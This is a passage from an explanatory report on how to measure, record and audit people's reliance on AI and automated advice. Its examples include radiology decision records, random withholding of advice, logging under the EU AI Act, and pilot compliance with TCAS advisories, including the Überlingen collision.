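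A larger human share of responsibility isn't always better. In Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), 60 students played factory inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green signal. When the lengths were hard to tell apart and the signal was accurate, their model predicted a human share of 12 percent for someone who used the signal perfectly. The students' share was 46 percent, and they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the signal.

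The entropy formula needs many decisions, so it can't be applied to one patient's scan. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two measures for single events. The first compares the probability a person should reach from all the evidence with the probabilities she would reach from the system alone and from her own observation alone. The closer the combined probability is to the one from her own observation, the larger her share of responsibility. The second measures how reasonable her action was, given what she knew and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

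In one example, a system raises an alarm that, on its own, implies a 72 percent chance of a real problem. The human's own observation implies a 1 percent chance, and combining the two correctly gives 8 percent. She dismisses the alarm. Her share of the information is 79 percent, and her decision scores as fully reasonable even though the problem turns out to be real.

This is close to what a negligence court wants to know about the radiologist who overrode a correct flag. The numbers are hard to find, because a radiologist can rarely say what probability she attached to a faint patch at the time, and she has a strong incentive to remember it as faint. The first measure also assumes that she combined the evidence perfectly, so it gives the share she ought to have had, which may differ from her actual share.

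### Hiding the advice at random

Random withholding measures reliance without requiring a first judgement. The AI analyses every scan, but the computer hides the result for a random half. The two groups of scans should then be alike on average, except that the radiologist sees the advice for only one. In the example, the radiologist's decisions would match about 90 percent of the hidden results and 97.4 percent of the visible ones, so seeing the advice would raise agreement by about 7.4 percentage points. With 500 scans in each group, the margin of error would be about three points either way.

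This method would also detect Dr Lund's abandoned phone call, because she would still make such calls when the result was hidden. But the screen has to show that no AI result is available. Otherwise she may assume that no flag means the AI found nothing.

It also avoids the risk that recording a first judgement changes how people use the advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation and people who saw it straight away. Guo and colleagues think that conclusion should be re-examined, because the best attainable scores differed between the two groups.

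The Spanish experiment with simulated patients hid an assistant's diagnoses at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment in a real court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. In randomly chosen cases only, the judge received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates how likely the person is to miss court or commit a new crime.

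Across 1,891 cases, seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. *Loomis*, a sentencing case from the same state, lacked this kind of evidence, though the 1,891 cases involved bail decisions and a different score.

A small overall effect doesn't prove that the score changed nothing, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, Imai and colleagues found weak signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

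Withholding the advice also has practical limits. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores may have learned which factors affect them, so her decisions without a score don't show what she would have done if the system had never existed. And once a hospital knows that an AI system catches bleeds its doctors miss, it can hardly withhold the results for half of its patients. It could delay them until the radiologist has filed a provisional report, but that amounts to asking for a first judgement before showing the advice.

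### What one refused applicant can prove

An experiment can establish the average effect of advice without establishing whether the advice changed the decision in a particular case. Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing certain applicants, and the bank shows or hides these recommendations at random. Loan officers refuse 80 percent of these applicants when they see the recommendation and 50 percent when they don't. Mr Haddad's loan officer saw the recommendation and refused him. The two rates alone don't determine how likely it is that the recommendation caused the refusal.

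Out of every 100 applicants in his position, the officers refused 80 and accepted 20. Chance alone determined which recommendations the officers saw, so they would have refused about 50 of the same 100 people without seeing any. The answer depends on how many of those 50 are among the 80 they refused.

All 50 who would have failed anyway could be among the 80 whom the officers refused. The recommendation would then have caused the other 30 refusals, which gives a minimum share of 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5 percent of refusals.

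At the other extreme, 20 of the 50 could be the 20 whom the officers accepted. The adverse recommendation would then have turned a refusal into a loan for those people, perhaps because it made an officer read the file again and notice a second income. Only 30 of the 80 would have been refused anyway, and the recommendation would have caused the other 50 refusals. The maximum is therefore 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5 percent.

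If *p₁* is the refusal rate with the advice and *p₀* the rate without it, the chance lies between (*p₁* − *p₀*) ÷ *p₁*, or 0 if that is negative, and (1 − *p₀*) ÷ *p₁*, or 1 if that is greater than 1. If adverse advice never prevents a refusal, the chance equals the lower limit.

The calculation depends on random assignment. If officers had chosen when to look at the recommendation, they might have looked mainly in doubtful cases, and the 50 percent would apply to a different kind of applicant. The calculation also assumes that one applicant's result doesn't affect another's, which may be false if the bank has a fixed sum to lend. It needs accurate rates too, and a small trial would estimate them less precisely and so widen the range.

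Civil courts generally ask whether a cause is more likely than not, and the range from 37.5 to 62.5 percent includes values above and below 50 percent. If the court assumes that adverse advice never helps anyone, Mr Haddad and the other 79 all lose, although the recommendation caused 30 of the 80 refusals. More data of the same kind wouldn't help him, because the minimum passes 50 percent only if the advice more than doubles the refusal rate, and a rate that starts at 50 percent can't more than double.

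Mr Haddad could do better with evidence about people more like himself. Suppose half of the 100 applicants have good incomes, and officers refuse 70 percent of them with the recommendation and 10 percent without it. They refuse 90 percent of the other half either way. The overall averages are still 80 and 50 percent. But if Mr Haddad has a good income, the chance that the recommendation caused his refusal is at least 60 ÷ 70, or 86 percent. If he doesn't, it is at most 10 ÷ 90, or 11 percent. Both sides would argue about which group he belongs to. If the officer wrote "approve" in a note before she saw the recommendation, that might settle the matter faster than statistics.

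### How people can game the measures

People have a reason to distort a measure if their liability or bonus depends on it, and the first judgement is the easiest part to distort. Suppose the radiologist opens the AI results on another screen and enters her intended final decision as her first judgement. The record then shows 974 matches, 26 disagreements and no switches. Her switch fraction falls from 74 percent to zero and her relative self-reliance rises from 50 to 100 percent, although her final decisions haven't changed. Randomly withholding AI results could expose her, because her first judgements would match the visible results far more often than the hidden ones.

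A careless first judgement instead makes reliance look higher than it is. If the doctor clicks the wrong answer on 100 easy scans that she would normally get right, and then accepts the AI's correction, the advice appears to have changed 174 decisions instead of 74. Her relative AI reliance rises to 154 out of 160, or 96 percent. A developer would welcome those figures in a trial of its product, and so would a doctor who hopes to blame the software for a mistake. She may not do this deliberately, since recording a first judgement is an extra chore and people hurry when they know they can correct the answer a moment later.

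People can manipulate the weight of advice in the same ways. If the loan officer who moved from 10 to 25 percent claims her first estimate was 24 percent, the weight falls from 75 to 17 percent.

Other measures are vulnerable even when the first judgement is honest:

- Anyone can score 100 percent on relative self-reliance by never switching, or on relative AI reliance by always switching, so either figure is worthless without the other.
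- A developer can lower the over-reliance rate by testing people on wrong advice that is easy to spot, or by dividing by all 1,000 decisions, which turns the radiologist's 50 percent into 2 percent.
- The losses that Guo and colleagues calculate depend on the points for each outcome. A hospital that sets a low price on a missed bleed will find that bad reliance costs it little.
- Douer and Meyer's share rises whenever decisions become less predictable. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every case would score 100 percent.

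The last trick is the most worrying in practice because occasionally overriding the software looks like independence. A reviewer who wants a respectable agreement rate can reject a few recommendations in low-stakes cases.

Deciders can also undermine random withholding. A radiologist who finds the AI's result hidden could ask a chatbot on her phone, which would make the two groups more alike and push the measured effect towards zero. Her employer could also shrink the effect by running the trial in a quiet month, when she has time to check everything.

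### When the advice is free text

A chatbot's answer about treatment or a drafted police report may have no single correct version to compare with the user's first judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user can accept a language model's argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse, and ask whether either counts as reliance. Agreement and switch fractions can't settle this, because they only work when there is one answer that the user either adopts or doesn't.

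Ibrahim and colleagues suggest edit distance, which counts the changes between a draft and the final text, as one substitute. It is easy to compute but treats all words alike. A radiologist who deletes "no" from "no bleeding" reverses the diagnosis with a tiny edit. If she instead rewrites every sentence in her own style but keeps the AI's conclusion, the edit distance is huge even though she may have relied on the AI completely.

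They also propose scoring how similar two texts are in meaning, which would handle the rewritten report better, and recording which parts of an output the user accepts. For a police report, recording this could mean listing each factual claim in the draft and noting whether the officer kept, changed or removed it. But a claim she kept may be one she would have written anyway. The list would also miss anything the draft left out. If the software omitted that the suspect had his hands up, and the officer didn't think to add it, that omission may be the draft's most important effect.

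A conversation is even harder to break into parts. A lawyer might ask a chatbot a dozen questions, each prompted by the previous answer. She might reject its final suggestion even though its first reply settled which legal claim she will pursue. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking influence turn by turn and recording whether users open the sources or ask follow-up questions. These actions are evidence of care, though a user can open a source without reading it.

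Their most ambitious proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome, so that a user over-relies when they rely on the model and don't get the result they wanted. This works for tasks such as writing code, where a program works or fails, but much less well for medicine. If a doctor sensibly follows sound advice and the patient still dies, this definition counts the doctor as having over-relied.

Asking the officer for a first judgement would mean having her write her own report before she sees the draft, which defeats the purpose of the software. A police department could instead withhold drafts at random, turning the tool off for half of incidents, and compare how often the finished reports mention a weapon, a threat or an injury. This could show that drafts make officers mention threats more often, but not whether, without the draft, the officer would have written "reached toward his waistband"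 in the report that led to one particular man's trial.

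## How to record and audit reliance

Randomly withholding advice can show how much a department relies on its software, but not how a radiologist reached the conclusions in a particular report. To investigate one case, a hospital needs a decision record, which is a stored account of what advice the system showed, when the advice appeared, and what the decider did before and after seeing it.

### One scan and its decision record

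Suppose Dr Lund's hospital now hides the AI result until she saves a first judgement. One night she opens the scan with the faint bright patch and types that it may be a bleed. She then sees the AI result and reports no bleeding.

| Field | Dr Lund's entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | 02:11:40, "possible bleed, will call a colleague" | Her opinion before the advice, if she hadn't already seen it |
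| Model version | 4.2 | Neither exposure nor reliance |
| Time the advice appeared | 02:11:52, on her screen | Exposure |
| What the screen showed | "No abnormality found" | What she was exposed to |
| Final decision | 02:12:20, "no bleeding" | Agreement; after a different first judgement, it suggests reliance |
| Reason for any change or override | "Patch is an imaging flaw" | Her own account, written afterwards |
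| Sign-off | 02:12:31, Dr Lund | Neither exposure nor reliance |

She switched to the AI's answer 28 seconds after it appeared. That is good evidence of reliance but not proof, because a second look at the patch might have changed her mind anyway. If the image viewer's log shows that she enlarged the patch and opened an earlier scan during those 28 seconds, her stated reason is more believable than if she did nothing in the viewer.

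The model version is still worth storing, because an investigator can run the same version on the same scan and check what it would have shown. The hospital should also note the scanner's software version. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the X-ray system tripled the AI's recall rate, so that the AI flagged nearly half of all images, although nobody had changed it.

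Recording what the screen showed is harder when the advice is the absence of a flag. A missing flag can mean that the software found nothing, is still working, or rejected the scan. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* encourages developers to tell users which of these happened and why. Without that information, Dr Lund's record could show that no flag appeared, but nobody reading it a year later could tell why.

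The first judgement also loses value if she learns the AI's advice some other way before recording it. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes Medica, a British company whose radiologists report hospital scans remotely. When the AI detects a bleed, a flag appears in the radiologist's list of waiting scans, so she knows the AI's opinion before she opens the images. Medica could hide the flag until she has recorded her own view, but the flag is there to get urgent scans read sooner. With software like this, a hospital may have to accept a first judgement that is only partly independent.

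Some people who rely on AI advice never sign anything. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a radiographer takes a CT scan of a child's head and notices something abnormal. She tells nobody because she assumes the AI will move urgent scans up the list. The hospital's software isn't designed for children, so it doesn't flag the scan, and the child's bleed isn't reported for several hours. The radiographer relied on the AI, but a decision record that starts when the radiologist opens the scan would not include her.

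### Making later changes visible

After a patient is hurt, anyone who can edit the record has a reason to change it. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* warns that a regulator may ask, months later, for proof that nobody modified a log. Tamper-evident storage makes changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

A common way to detect changes to a log uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a different one. When Dr Lund saves "possible bleed", the system calculates a code for that entry, say 7F3A. It copies 7F3A into the next entry before calculating that entry's code, and does the same for each entry that follows. If somebody later changes "possible bleed" to "no bleeding", the altered entry's code no longer matches the 7F3A stored in the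 next entry.

An administrator with full control of the system could change an entry and recalculate every code after it. The hospital can guard against this by sending the latest code each day to an outsider, such as a regulator or another hospital. The code reveals nothing about patients, and if anyone at the hospital later rewrote older entries, the recalculated code would not match the outsider's copy. Staff can still correct mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

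This protects only what the system recorded. If Dr Lund entered a false first judgement, the log would preserve it perfectly.

### What existing clinical records show

Hospitals already have decades of override records from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), by Nanji and colleagues, covered more than 150,000 alerts in American outpatient care. Doctors overrode about half of them, and the researchers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate.

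An override rate of 90 percent could mean that doctors are careless or that most of the warnings are useless. A doctor may see the same warning every time she renews a prescription that the patient has taken safely for years. She may also override a warning but order a blood test to watch for the problem, which is a sensible response even though the log counts it as a rejection. Accepted warnings are just as hard to interpret, since some of the doctors who accept them would have noticed the problem anyway. A hospital can't use these figures to set a normal override rate for AI.

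A log of who opened each document could show that nobody opened a particular AI result. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Documentation* (2011), Hripcsak and colleagues used such logs at an American teaching hospital and found that about 16 percent of clinical notes went unread. Those notes were written by doctors and nurses, not by AI.

Access logs are much better at ruling out reliance than at establishing it. If nobody opened the result, and no flag or colleague passed it on, nobody relied on it. If Dr Lund opened it, the log shows only exposure. Even a record of exposure can mislead when people share a login or leave a screen open, and users can miss what is on the screen. In *Lowe*, the surgeon could approve a page without scrolling to the correct start time for the oxygen monitoring.

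### What the professional bodies recommend

The American College of Radiology wrote its guidance with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, and the college's council approved it in 2026, according to The ICE Community (2026). Under the guidance, radiology practices "may" monitor whether users engage with the AI's output and how often they override or modify it, to find people who need training or support and models that aren't working well. Practices should also consider whether radiologists report the AI output, which some states may require by law, and whether they say they agree or disagree with it.

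The guidance advises against permanently storing AI output unless a radiologist has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. This makes sense for the patient's chart, where another doctor might mistake an unchecked flag for a diagnosis. But a hospital that applied it to every system could delete the flags that radiologists had ignored, leaving its decision records incomplete. Keeping the output in a separate audit log would avoid this.

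The college says its guidance does not set a legal standard of care and cautions against using it in lawsuits over clinical decisions. Courts may not always agree. The guidance cites an Iowa court that refused to treat an earlier college standard as a national rule, and an Arizona judge who considered such standards useful in deciding what care a doctor owed.

The Royal College of Radiologists tells British radiology departments to track how often radiologists and the AI disagree, and to assess what the disagreements mean for patients. For example, if disagreement over collapsed lungs rose from 3 to 8 percent over two consecutive audits, the department could review the affected cases and watch new ones more closely.

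A rise in disagreement between the radiologists and the software is a good warning that the software has deteriorated. A fall can be more worrying when the concern is over-reliance. If disagreement drops from 8 to 3 percent, the software may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking it. The figure is the same in both cases, so a department should investigate large changes in either direction.

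Comparing the AI with the final report can also hide mistakes that the radiologist adopted from the AI. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers to check AI output against laboratory results or the patient's outcome, but accepts the radiologist's report when nothing better is available. The American college's Assess-AI registry also compares AI output with findings that a language model extracts from radiology reports, as The ICE Community explains. If the AI misses a bleed and Dr Lund adopts the mistake, her report agrees with the AI and the comparison counts the result as correct. The software therefore appears more accurate as radiologists rely on it more.

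The British guidance describes a partial solution called shadow mode, in which the software analyses scans but doctors can't see the results, so the AI can't influence their reports. A department can then compare disagreement between doctors and the software before and after doctors start seeing the results. This is weaker evidence than withholding results at random, because staff, patients and scanners may also change between the two periods.

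### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will require some logging for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, developers must build these systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

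The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these three articles along with the other high-risk rules. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI that counts as high-risk under product safety law, which includes many medical devices. The 2028 date may not be final for hospitals, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the list of product laws that brings medical devices under these rules.

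For a system put on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that installs scan-reading software in 2027 might therefore never have to keep these logs.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after sale, but it lists what they must contain only for remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of facial recognition. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. They don't have to record what the verifier thought before seeing the match. Technical standards could specify the rest, but by October 2026 only one of the planned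 standards for high-risk systems was ready, according to an update of the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

A hospital could therefore follow the Act and still be unable to tell Dr Lund from Dr Osei. It could also lose the evidence before anyone asks for it, since patients often sue more than six months after an injury. But the Act requires hospitals to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could argue that they should keep them for longer.

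The rule for police is stricter. Officers who use facial recognition on recorded footage must document each use in the case file, whether or not they relied on the result. The American detectives who credited "investigative means" would have broken that rule even if the software had contributed very little.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose Dr Lund's department reports 1,000 head scans in a month. The auditor starts with a random sample of 100. She adds every case in which the final report differs from the first judgement, because reliance is easiest to see there.

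Medica's audits are a useful model for the reading itself. Pettet and colleagues describe how the company's software picked 1,416 head scans at random from 27,432. After duplicates were removed, 30 experienced radiologists, none of whom checked their own reports, reviewed 1,315 of the scans. Each auditor looked at the scan before opening the original report and the AI result. This order matters because an auditor who sees the AI's answer first may rely on it too.

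The auditors disagreed with the AI on 85 scans. It had missed 16 bleeds and flagged 69 that weren't there. The researchers, some of whom worked for the software's developer, used these disagreements to measure the AI's accuracy and did not report whether the original radiologists had made the same mistakes. An audit of reliance should check whether they did, because over-reliance could have happened on those 85 scans and the auditors already had the original reports.

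Next, Dr Lund's auditor looks for missing records by comparing the decision log with a count that the radiologists don't control, such as the scanner's own list. If the scanner made 1,000 scans and the log contains 940 records, she needs an explanation for the other 60. The explanation may be innocent. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, report that their software excluded 1.4 percent of X-rays because of the patient's age or the angle of the image. Missing records are more suspicious if they cluster around one radiologist or around patients who later complained. This check won't detect a doctor who consulted a chatbot on her own phone.

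The auditor then compares the time spent with the work claimed. If a report describes a full review of 150 images that were open for only nine seconds, the auditor should ask how that was possible. A short time doesn't prove that the review was nominal, because experienced radiologists can dismiss an obvious false alarm almost instantly. A long time is even weaker evidence of a real review, since the radiologist may have left the images open while away from the screen. The fairest comparison is with the same person's usual time on similar scans without AI.

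To find out whether staff notice wrong advice, the hospital has to show them some. It should never do this with a current patient's scan, because somebody might act on the false result before anyone corrects it. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that staff practise overriding incorrect results in a setting away from patients, and a hospital could turn this exercise into a test. The test could use old scans with known outcomes and actual mistakes made by the hospital's own software. Staff should know that the test contains wrong advice, but not which scans it applies to.

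A realistic test contains few AI mistakes. Medica's AI was wrong on about 6.5 percent of scans, so a test of 200 scans would include 13 wrong results. If a radiologist followed four of them, her true rate of following wrong results could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 61 percent. Pooling results from 20 radiologists would give a useful figure for the department, though it would probably be too low, because people take more care when they know somebody is testing them.

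The auditor then checks the written reasons. She enlarges the patch on Dr Lund's scan and asks whether a competent radiologist could take it for an imaging flaw. She also looks for reasons that contradict the log, such as "AI result considered" when nobody opened it, and for the same sentence in 40 different reports. Writing only "disagree with AI" does not count as giving a reason. Radiologists who override a flag can usually be specific. Medica's auditors recorded a cause for 64 of the 69 false flags, most often patient movement, a tumour or a calcium deposit.

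The last step is to follow up on people whose figures stand out. In a discussion at a radiology congress in March 2026, the radiologist Hugh Harvey suggested that the AI is probably the problem if everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with it, but that if only one radiologist does, it may be the radiologist (reported in Carey 2026, *ECR*).

She may also be the best radiologist in the department, or the one who reads the hardest scans, so the auditor has to check whether she or the AI was right. If radiologists disagree with the AI on 5 percent of scans on average, one who reads 100 scans could easily disagree on anywhere from one to ten by chance. Someone who never disagrees over several hundred scans deserves as much attention as someone who disagrees constantly.

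### What an audit costs

The chest X-ray study gives an idea of how much work it takes to check reports after radiologists have signed them. Topff and colleagues ran commercial software on 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals and on the radiologists' reports. The software flagged a possible discrepancy in 5,289 cases (21.1 percent). A radiologist employed by the developer reviewed them all and judged that 47 contained a clinically relevant miss. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those: 25 lung nodules, six collapsed lungs and four patches of dense lung tissue.

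The hospitals rejected the other 12 because seven were not clearly there, three were already known and hadn't changed, and two were not clinically relevant. The developer's radiologist had worked without the patients' earlier scans, which may explain the three known findings.

That means 151 flags for every confirmed miss, but the developer's radiologist reviewed all 5,289 flags in less than five hours. That is an average of about three seconds per flag and less than nine minutes per confirmed miss. The hospitals' radiologists then had only 47 cases to review.

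The speed is also a reason for caution, because three seconds is not much longer than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. The reviewer had good reason to be quick, since most flags were plainly false and some appeared only because a report used a vague phrase such as "known extensive disease". But the reviewer saw the AI's findings from the start, and the study doesn't include a second check of the 5,242 flags that the reviewer dismissed. Nobody searched the 19,815 unflagged X-rays for misses either, so the reports could contain more than 35 mistakes.

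The study measured missed findings. Auditing reliance would take more work, because someone has to read each scan afresh and then go through its decision record. At ten minutes a case, which is only a guess, a sample of 100 would take nearly 17 hours. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests auditing high-risk uses more often and in greater depth than low-risk ones, so that the checks don't cancel out the time AI saves.

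### Objections from the people on record

A decision record shows how fast a radiologist works, when she hesitates and how often she changes her mind. Staff may reasonably see that as surveillance, a problem airlines also face with flight data monitoring. A hospital can limit the surveillance by giving managers figures for the whole department and showing individual results only to a senior colleague responsible for training.

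Limiting access only partly answers the objection, because people who know that someone is watching may still rely less on good advice, as Almog's freelancers did. A hospital that reports only how often each radiologist switches to the AI's answer could make its doctors less accurate. It would do better to report how often those switches were correct, though nobody has tested whether that removes the problem.

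Radiologists also object to the extra work. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, note that some already explain in their reports why they disagree with the AI's false alarms, which slows them down and causes resentment. If recording a first judgement takes ten seconds per scan, it adds ten minutes to a shift of 60 scans.

A hospital could reduce the work of recording by prompting radiologists to enter a first judgement on a random tenth of scans, which would take about a minute per shift. The computer can automatically record the model version, the display and the times for every scan. A tenth is enough to study the department. But if a patient is injured, there is a 90 percent chance that her radiologist recorded no first judgement, which would have been the most helpful part of the record. Hospitals have to decide whether they want the record mainly for learning or as evidence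 in individual cases, because collecting evidence requires far more work.

The hardest objection is that the record can become evidence against the person who kept it. Carey reports that some radiologists at the March congress worried about this. Harvey replied that single cases matter less than trends, which is true for a department monitoring its software but not for a lawsuit, which is about a single case.

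The record would protect some radiologists. Dr Osei could show that she typed "no bleeding" before the AI result appeared and so did not rely on it, though she would still have to defend her reading of the scan. An override would also be easier to defend if the radiologist had recorded a specific reason for it.

None of this helps Dr Lund, whose record shows that she suspected a bleed, planned to call a colleague, and dropped that plan 28 seconds after the software found nothing. Unless the law protects such records, her safest course in future is to enter "unclear" as her first judgement on every difficult scan. An auditor would eventually notice the pattern but could not recover what she had thought.

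## What aviation records show about following automated advice

Airline pilots already work under the kind of recording that some radiologists fear. Onboard recorders store the aircraft's movements and what the crew said, while ground radar tracks its path. Pilots also receive automated advice from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS uses fixed rules rather than modern AI, but pilots still have to decide whether to act on its advice, and investigators seldom need them to admit relying on it.

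### What TCAS advises and what pilots must do

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. It works independently of air traffic control. When another aircraft comes close, a voice in the cockpit announces "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots can look for it and prepare. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The advisory usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, the body that coordinates European air traffic.

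*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) explains that the advice is always vertical because TCAS measures horizontal positions too imprecisely. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate to give compatible advisories, for example by telling one aircraft to climb and the other to descend.

Pilots have five seconds to start responding to a first advisory and generally two and a half seconds if the advice then changes. They must follow the current advisory even if a controller has told them to do something else. They then inform the controller, who should give them no new instructions until they report that the conflict is over. Pilots may depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and a warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground takes priority.

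### The Überlingen collision

The rules on conflicting instructions were less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were both flying at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany under the same controller in Zurich. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing, with two pilots, was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the aircraft's recorders, the data stored in both TCAS units, and radio and radar recordings. The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

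| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Pilot starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; pilot responds about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
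| 21:35:19 | Descending | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Three seconds after the first advisory in the Tupolev, its copilot, who had no official duties on that flight and was sitting behind the other pilots, pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "descend?" The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The Boeing's crew did not tell him they were descending until 16 seconds after he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev.

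The BFU found two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the advisory. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS regulations, and an air traffic company that had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was in preparation when the aircraft collided, describes an earlier case in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of an advisory.

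The Tupolev crew relied on the controller and overrode TCAS, so a duty triggered by reliance on the automated advice would not have applied to them. Nor would it apply to the radiologist who overrode a correct flag. But investigators had unusually good evidence of why the crew descended, because the cockpit voice recorder captured the instructor giving the reason before anyone knew there would be an accident.

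### One rule for conflicting instructions

The BFU concluded that "only one procedure can be permitted", which is that the crew must comply with the advisory without delay and tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the few seconds available. TCAS also depends on both crews following its advisories. The Boeing's advisory to descend made sense only if the Tupolev climbed.

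The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has since adopted the same priority, and national regulators apply it too. In *Resolution advisories* (2025), the Swiss regulator, BAZL, tells pilots to obey the advice immediately even if it contradicts air traffic control.

A clear rule did not always stop crews from disregarding TCAS. In June 2011, two aircraft over Switzerland received coordinated TCAS advisories after a controller's mistake. One crew's advisory was to climb, but the crew followed the controller's clearance to descend, and the aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically. Both pilots in that crew were managers at their airline, according to the *TCAS RA Survey* page on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website. Investigators could not explain why the pilots followed the controller instead of TCAS.

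### How often pilots follow the advice

The most recent detailed figures come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), which used a year of EUROCONTROL radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder sends the details to radar stations on the ground. The radar also shows whether the aircraft then climbed or descended, and how fast, so Michalski and Drozdowski could compare the advice with the aircraft's movement without asking the pilots.

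Pilots' responses were judged in two ways. The strict method looks only at the aircraft's vertical speed a fixed number of seconds after the advisory. The lenient method also considers how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending beforehand, and so how much a good pilot could have changed the vertical speed by then.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
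| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The large difference in the "opposite" row comes mainly from advisories to level off, which were about two-thirds of the total. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS advises the pilot to level off. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, then slows the climb at the expected rate of about 480 feet per minute each second. After three seconds of slowing, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Under the strict method, this can count as the opposite of the advice, although the pilot did what the designers of TCAS expected.

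*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international pilots' and controllers' associations (IFALPA and IFATCA), repeats the figure of 34 percent. The associations were responding to the first edition of the study, which used only the strict method. Michalski and Drozdowski now think that method may overcount opposite responses, though they would need data from the aircraft to be sure.

Even by the lenient method, pilots followed only 30 percent of advisories to climb and 34 percent of those to descend. In almost a quarter of these cases, the radar detected no response. These advisories are the most similar to the ones at Überlingen.

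Even the lenient method measures agreement rather than reliance. If an aircraft is already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS advises a climb, the method counts the advice as followed even if the pilot does nothing. That probably helps explain why compliance with climb advisories was 40 percent among aircraft already climbing but 9 percent among those flying level. Michalski and Drozdowski's figures don't support the similar pattern they report for descents, since compliance was 37 percent among aircraft already descending and 43 percent among those climbing.

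Newer sources mostly count advisories without showing how pilots responded. CANSO (2025), an association of air traffic service providers, has a dashboard that tracks how often advisories occurred up to December 2025. IATA planned to add the lenient measure to its shared database in 2025. That database also has gaps because airline participation is low, according to IATA's *SIRM Insights*.

### What pilots report about themselves

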